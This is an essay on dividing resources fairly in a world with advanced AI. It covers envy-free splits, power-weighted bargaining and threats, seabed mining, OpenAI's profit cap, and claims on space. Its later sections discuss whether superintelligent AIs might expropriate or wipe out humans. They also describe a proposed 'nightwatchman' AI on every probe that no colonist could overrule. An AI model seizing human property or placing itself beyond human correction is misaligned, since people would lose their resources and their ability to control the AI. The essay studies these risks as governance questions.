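A party that gains even slightly from every extra unit prefers the larger share, even if each unit is worth less to it than the last. Diminishing value therefore doesn't by itself make an unequal split envy-free. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that gain far more from them, and 0.01 per cent to humans. They suggest that humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. But this split wouldn't be envy-free unless humans had no use at all for a larger share.

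Some uses of computing power require a minimum amount. Suppose A and B each need 60 of the 100 units to train a model and gain nothing from fewer. An equal split is envy-free but useless to both, and any split that lets one of them train its model makes the other envious. The general theorem that envy-free and efficient divisions exist doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people like mixtures at least as well as extremes. A and B could take turns using all 100 units if neither minds waiting.

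With more parties and several goods, even finding out whether an envy-free and efficient division exists can be difficult. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (Aziz, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is NP-hard with three or more goods and minimum amounts of this kind, so no known method is fast in every large case.

### Unbounded and infinite values

If a party values its share linearly, that value grows without limit as the share grows. The envy test still works, because any finite share has a finite value and a larger share is worth more.

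Infinite values can stop fairness tests from ruling out very unequal splits. Suppose A thinks any amount of computing power would let it live forever, and puts an infinite value on that. If A gets 1 unit and B gets 99, both shares have infinite value to A, so the envy inequality holds for A. If B values computing power in the same way, every split that gives both parties something passes the envy test. The proportional test doesn't rule out any of these splits either, because half of an infinite value is still infinite.

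One fix is to ask the parties which share they would choose, since envy depends only on how a party ranks the shares. If A prefers 99 units because they would make each day of its endless life better, A envies B even though both shares have infinite value. If A is indifferent between 1 unit and 99, it has no reason to complain about getting 1.

Asking for a choice also helps when a share gives only a chance of something infinitely valuable. A 1 per cent chance and a 99 per cent chance both have infinite expected value, but almost anyone would choose the 99 per cent chance.

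## Getting powerful parties to agree and keep the agreement

Even if every party reports its values honestly, no party has to accept the resulting division. Each party will compare its share with its outside option, which is what it can secure without joining the agreement.

### When the stronger party can walk away

Suppose A and B can produce 100 units of computing power by pooling their chips and power plants. Alone, A could produce 60 and B could produce 10. Both value computing power linearly, so 50/50 is the only envy-free split. A refuses it because it would get 10 fewer units than it could produce alone. The two then work separately and produce 70 units instead of 100.

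Out of a total of 100, A accepts any share of at least 60 and B accepts any share of at least 10, so every workable deal gives A between 60 and 90. The Shapley value splits the 30 gained by cooperating equally, giving A 75 and B 25. B gets 15 more than it would alone, but it envies A, as it would under any split that A accepts.

This conflict can disappear when the parties want different things. The envy-free market division of the data centre's hours was worth 70 to A, so A would have stayed even if it could have got 60 from a centre of its own. The conflict is hardest to avoid with money or general-purpose computing power, because everyone's preferences for them are much the same.

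### Judging the trade instead of the result

One repair is to apply the envy test to what each party gains or gives up, rather than to what it ends up with. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed this in 1972, as did David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. If party i starts with ωᵢ and makes the trade tᵢ, the trades are envy-free when Vᵢ(ωᵢ + tᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(ωᵢ + tⱼ) for every other party j whose trade i has enough to make.

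Suppose each computing task needs one chip and one unit of electricity. Party A starts with 100 chips and 60 units of electricity, and Party B starts with 20 chips and 60 units. A then swaps 20 chips for 20 units of B's electricity.

| | Tasks before the trade | Tasks after the trade | Tasks if it had made the other's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Neither party would rather have made the other's trade, although B would much prefer A's 80 tasks to its own 40. The 75/25 split passes a similar test because A and B each gain 15 by cooperating.

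Schmeidler and Vind also proposed a stricter version, in which each party may repeat and combine any of the trades on offer. Thomson reports that trades at market prices always pass it, and that under weak conditions no other trades do.

The repair leaves the starting inequality in place. B has no complaint about the swap, but the test doesn't cover why A began with five times as many chips. Thomson also points out that fair trades from a fair start can lead to an unfair result. Two parties can begin with a wasteful division in which neither envies the other, trade at market prices, and end with one envying the other.

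### Compromise in proportion to power

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that bargains are unavoidably weighted by power, whatever people think is fair. He imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

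The two sides could instead remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and keep some of everything else. Tomasik supposes that this would be worth 60 to each side. If one side had a better chance of winning, it could demand more. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that well-informed states should prefer to settle on terms close to each side's chance of victory rather than go to war.

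Tomasik is describing what parties will accept and doesn't claim that it is just. His argument also depends on the parties agreeing about each side's chance of winning. If each movement thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects 70 from fighting and turns down the compromise worth 60. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, which makes such disagreements hard to settle.

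How much a party values extra resources also matters. Suppose A can either take half of 1,000,000 units for certain or fight, with a 90 per cent chance of getting them all and a 10 per cent chance of ending up with 1 unit.

| How A values resources | Value of half for certain | Expected value of fighting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value | 500,000 | 900,000 | Fight |
| Logarithmic value (base 10) | 5.7 | 5.4 | Share |

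A party with logarithmic value gains as much from going from 10 units to 100 as from 100,000 to 1,000,000. It therefore fears losing nearly everything more than it wants the second half of the resources. It would accept about 251,000 units rather than fight, even though it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Power-weighted compromise describes bargaining between parties with linear value well, but cautious parties may settle on very different terms.

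The result depends on what the loser keeps. If A would have about 1,000 units after a defeat instead of 1, fighting becomes slightly better for A than a guaranteed half, even with logarithmic value. Making defeat less harmful could therefore make an equal split harder to negotiate.

Linear value doesn't make war inevitable. A would still accept 900,000 units, and if B also has linear value, B's 10 per cent chance of winning is worth only about 100,000. Any damage that fighting would cause widens the range of deals both would accept. Tomasik describes a harder case, in which a party's value grows with the square of its resources. Half the resources are then worth only a quarter as much to that party as all of them, so it prefers a 50 per cent chance of everything to a guaranteed half.

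### Early deals and threats

A deal may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will be strongest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a case in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. If each has an even chance of getting 1,000,000 units or 1, and values resources by their base-10 logarithm, a guaranteed 500,000 units is worth 5.7 to each and the gamble is worth 3.

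The agreement becomes harder to keep once one country has pulled ahead and no longer needs the insurance it provides. In Forethought's scenario, the deal holds partly because AI lets the parties bind themselves in advance and partly because third parties enforce it.

But a party that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose A and B have agreed on a 75/25 split, and B then commits to using 5 of its units on sabotage that would destroy 30 of A's, unless A gives it 25. A loses less by giving in, which leaves each with 50. That split is envy-free, so the envy-freeness test can't be used to distinguish a fair agreement from successful extortion. If A refuses and B carries out its threat, A has 45 and B has 20, a combined loss of 35.

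In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat threats as a serious problem for moral compromise. They think that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, we are most likely to reach one through partial agreement about values combined with trade. But trade works only under the right conditions, and threats could destroy much of the gain. Unlike an outside option, which limits what a party can lose by walking away, a threat lets a party profit from making the other worse off than if they had never met.

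### The seabed and OpenAI's profit cap

The international rules for deep seabed mining include a version of cut-and-choose. Under Annex III of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an applicant must propose a site big enough for two mining operations and divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beyond national waters, then picks one part to reserve for its own mining arm or for developing countries. The applicant gets a contract for the other part.

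The applicant usually knows more about the site than the Authority does, and could try to make the richer part look poorer. The convention therefore requires the applicant to hand over its survey data. The Authority has 45 days to choose a part, and can take another 45 days if it asks an independent expert to check that the data are complete.

These safeguards only affect companies that apply to the Authority. The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 American law lets its government issue its own licences for seabed mining. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to speed up these licences, including for areas beyond any country's waters. Within a week The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, applied through its American subsidiary for a permit to mine.

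An American permit does not require the applicant to give up half its site. The United States had never promised the convention's members that it would follow their rules, and they couldn't remove its outside option of issuing its own permits. They can still make that option less attractive by refusing to recognise American permits or to buy the metal.

OpenAI's profit cap failed differently, because the company had adopted it voluntarily. When OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company to raise money in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises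 more than tenfold after 15 years.

The change wasn't simply a loss for the nonprofit. Suppose investors had put in $1 billion under the original cap and nobody else had a claim on the returns.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's amount under the cap | Nonprofit's amount with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

In this simplified case, which ignores the right to extra shares, the nonprofit does better with its 26 per cent than it would have under the cap until returns pass about $135 billion. The cap was meant for an outcome in which AI made the company extraordinarily rich, and it would then have paid the nonprofit far more.

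Altman told staff in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. Investors also had leverage. SoftBank had said it could cut its planned investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, and both negotiated conditions before letting it proceed. The wider public, which the nonprofit was supposed to benefit, had no contract to enforce. The company-share proposals of 2026 could have the same weakness if a company can later rewrite its own commitment.

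### Dividing space before anyone leaves

Some proposals would divide the resources of space, which advanced AI might make it possible to reach and use. Tomasik thinks this would be easiest before the first self-replicating probes leave. Each faction could receive a region, or the factions could agree on one compromise and build it into every probe, so that nobody would gain by seizing extra territory.

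Existing law leaves much of this open. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon and other celestial bodies as national territory. But Salter (2026) reports in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that on 3 November 2026 the White House declared the solar system open to development and permanent settlement by American citizens.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, offers a more detailed plan. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and humanity delays building it until 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the epilogue, people receive claims on space resources and can sell them, and a tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement on space governance considers delaying sales and releasing the resources in stages,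 with 10 per cent now, another 10 per cent in a century and another in a millennium.

People with equal claims would still have unequal budgets, because they would also bring their existing wealth to the market. The rich could buy galaxies from people who needed money on Earth. The epilogue accepts that some people would end up with far more than others. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent, because many citizens cheaply sold the vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, and a small group gained control. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also block trades that both sides wanted.

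Releasing resources in stages would let later generations correct mistakes. It would also give people who can copy themselves more time to multiply before the next release, unless the rules stopped copies from gaining extra shares.

The supplement warns against dividing space according to bargaining power. If people expect this, they will spend the period of rapid AI progress trying to strengthen their bargaining positions instead of cooperating to reduce its dangers. In the 75/25 example, suppose A uses 3 units to raise what it could produce alone from 60 to 70. Splitting the surplus then gives A 80, or 77 after subtracting the 3 units. A gains 2 units and B loses 5, while A's extra capacity goes unused because the two still cooperate.

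A could also weaken B's outside option. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* that occupying the best orbits and lunar sites could make a rival's $1 trillion programme 5 to 7 per cent more expensive, which would hardly keep it out. A system of space-based interceptors designed to shoot down rivals' rockets might cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up. The United States could afford that, so a rival's ability to go to space alone may depend on whether the leading country allows it.

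### Whether AIs would respect human property

All these plans assume that human claims would still count once AIs were more powerful than people. Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks this assumption shows a lack of imagination. Lermen argues that even human survival depends on many specific conditions, and that a superintelligence could have many goals that would lead it to wipe us out. It would be stranger still for such an AI to let people keep galaxies because they once owned shares in an AI company.

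Assadi argues that AIs would have a reason to keep property rights. If AIs own things and trade with one another, they need secure ownership, and seizing human property could put their own at risk. Suppose humans own 1 unit out of 100 and AIs own the rest. If taking the humans' unit carries a 5 per cent chance of a conflict that destroys half of the AIs' holdings, the AIs would lose about 2.5 units on average to gain 1.

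The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* models the relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, even though both would be better off at peace. It proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides have something to gain from continued trade.

Lermen's objection applies most strongly to an AI that wants something incompatible with human survival, or that faces no rivals and so doesn't need property law. Assadi's argument is stronger if there are many AIs that can't easily tell who would be expropriated next. But they might find a clear line between human and AI property. European colonists, for example, often protected one another's property while taking land from the people who already lived there. Gains from trade may not protect humans for long either, because those gains shrink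 as AIs become less dependent on human work.

### An enforcer on every probe

Even parties that respect property would struggle to police an agreement across space. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. The most distant members would need 55 million years to send their representatives' data and another 55 million to learn the result. If members sent inspectors to one another's galaxies, the hosts could destroy the inspectors, and nobody nearby would stop them.

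Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run blissful minds that Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl can hardly tell from that distance what Andy's computers are doing. If he learns of a breach 2 million years later, he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation on Earth, but they offer little protection when delays are this long.

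Forethought, developing a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement, proposes putting the enforcer where the breach would happen. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state. The AI would keep enough power over the new colony that nobody there could overrule it, and would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy. It would protect property, stop wasteful races for territory, and prevent colonists from destroying the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale. It could also enforce contracts such as Earl and Andy's, but would otherwise leave colonists to govern themselves.

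The proposal's authors concede several drawbacks:

- The rules could lock in a mistake. Strict rules that are hard to change might block moral progress, while loose ones might let dangerous people find a way around them or rewrite them.
- One bug could affect every colony if all the nightwatchmen were identical. Using many designs reduces that danger but makes it likelier that at least one is flawed.
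- Surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility in a star system, which some people would find incompatible with privacy or self-government. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but nothing would then prevent colonies from creating suffering.

The authors would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow rules. They think such provably secure systems will likely become possible, but they wouldn't trust any current government with that power.

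The nightwatchman also can't enforce the agreement that creates it. Something on Earth must stop a country from launching a probe without a nightwatchman, and the country most able to launch first has the least reason to accept that rule. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* earlier proposed a treaty between the United States and China centred on a similar AI. Interceptors like those Stone and colleagues describe might stop unauthorised launches, but whoever controlled them could also decide which launches to authorise.
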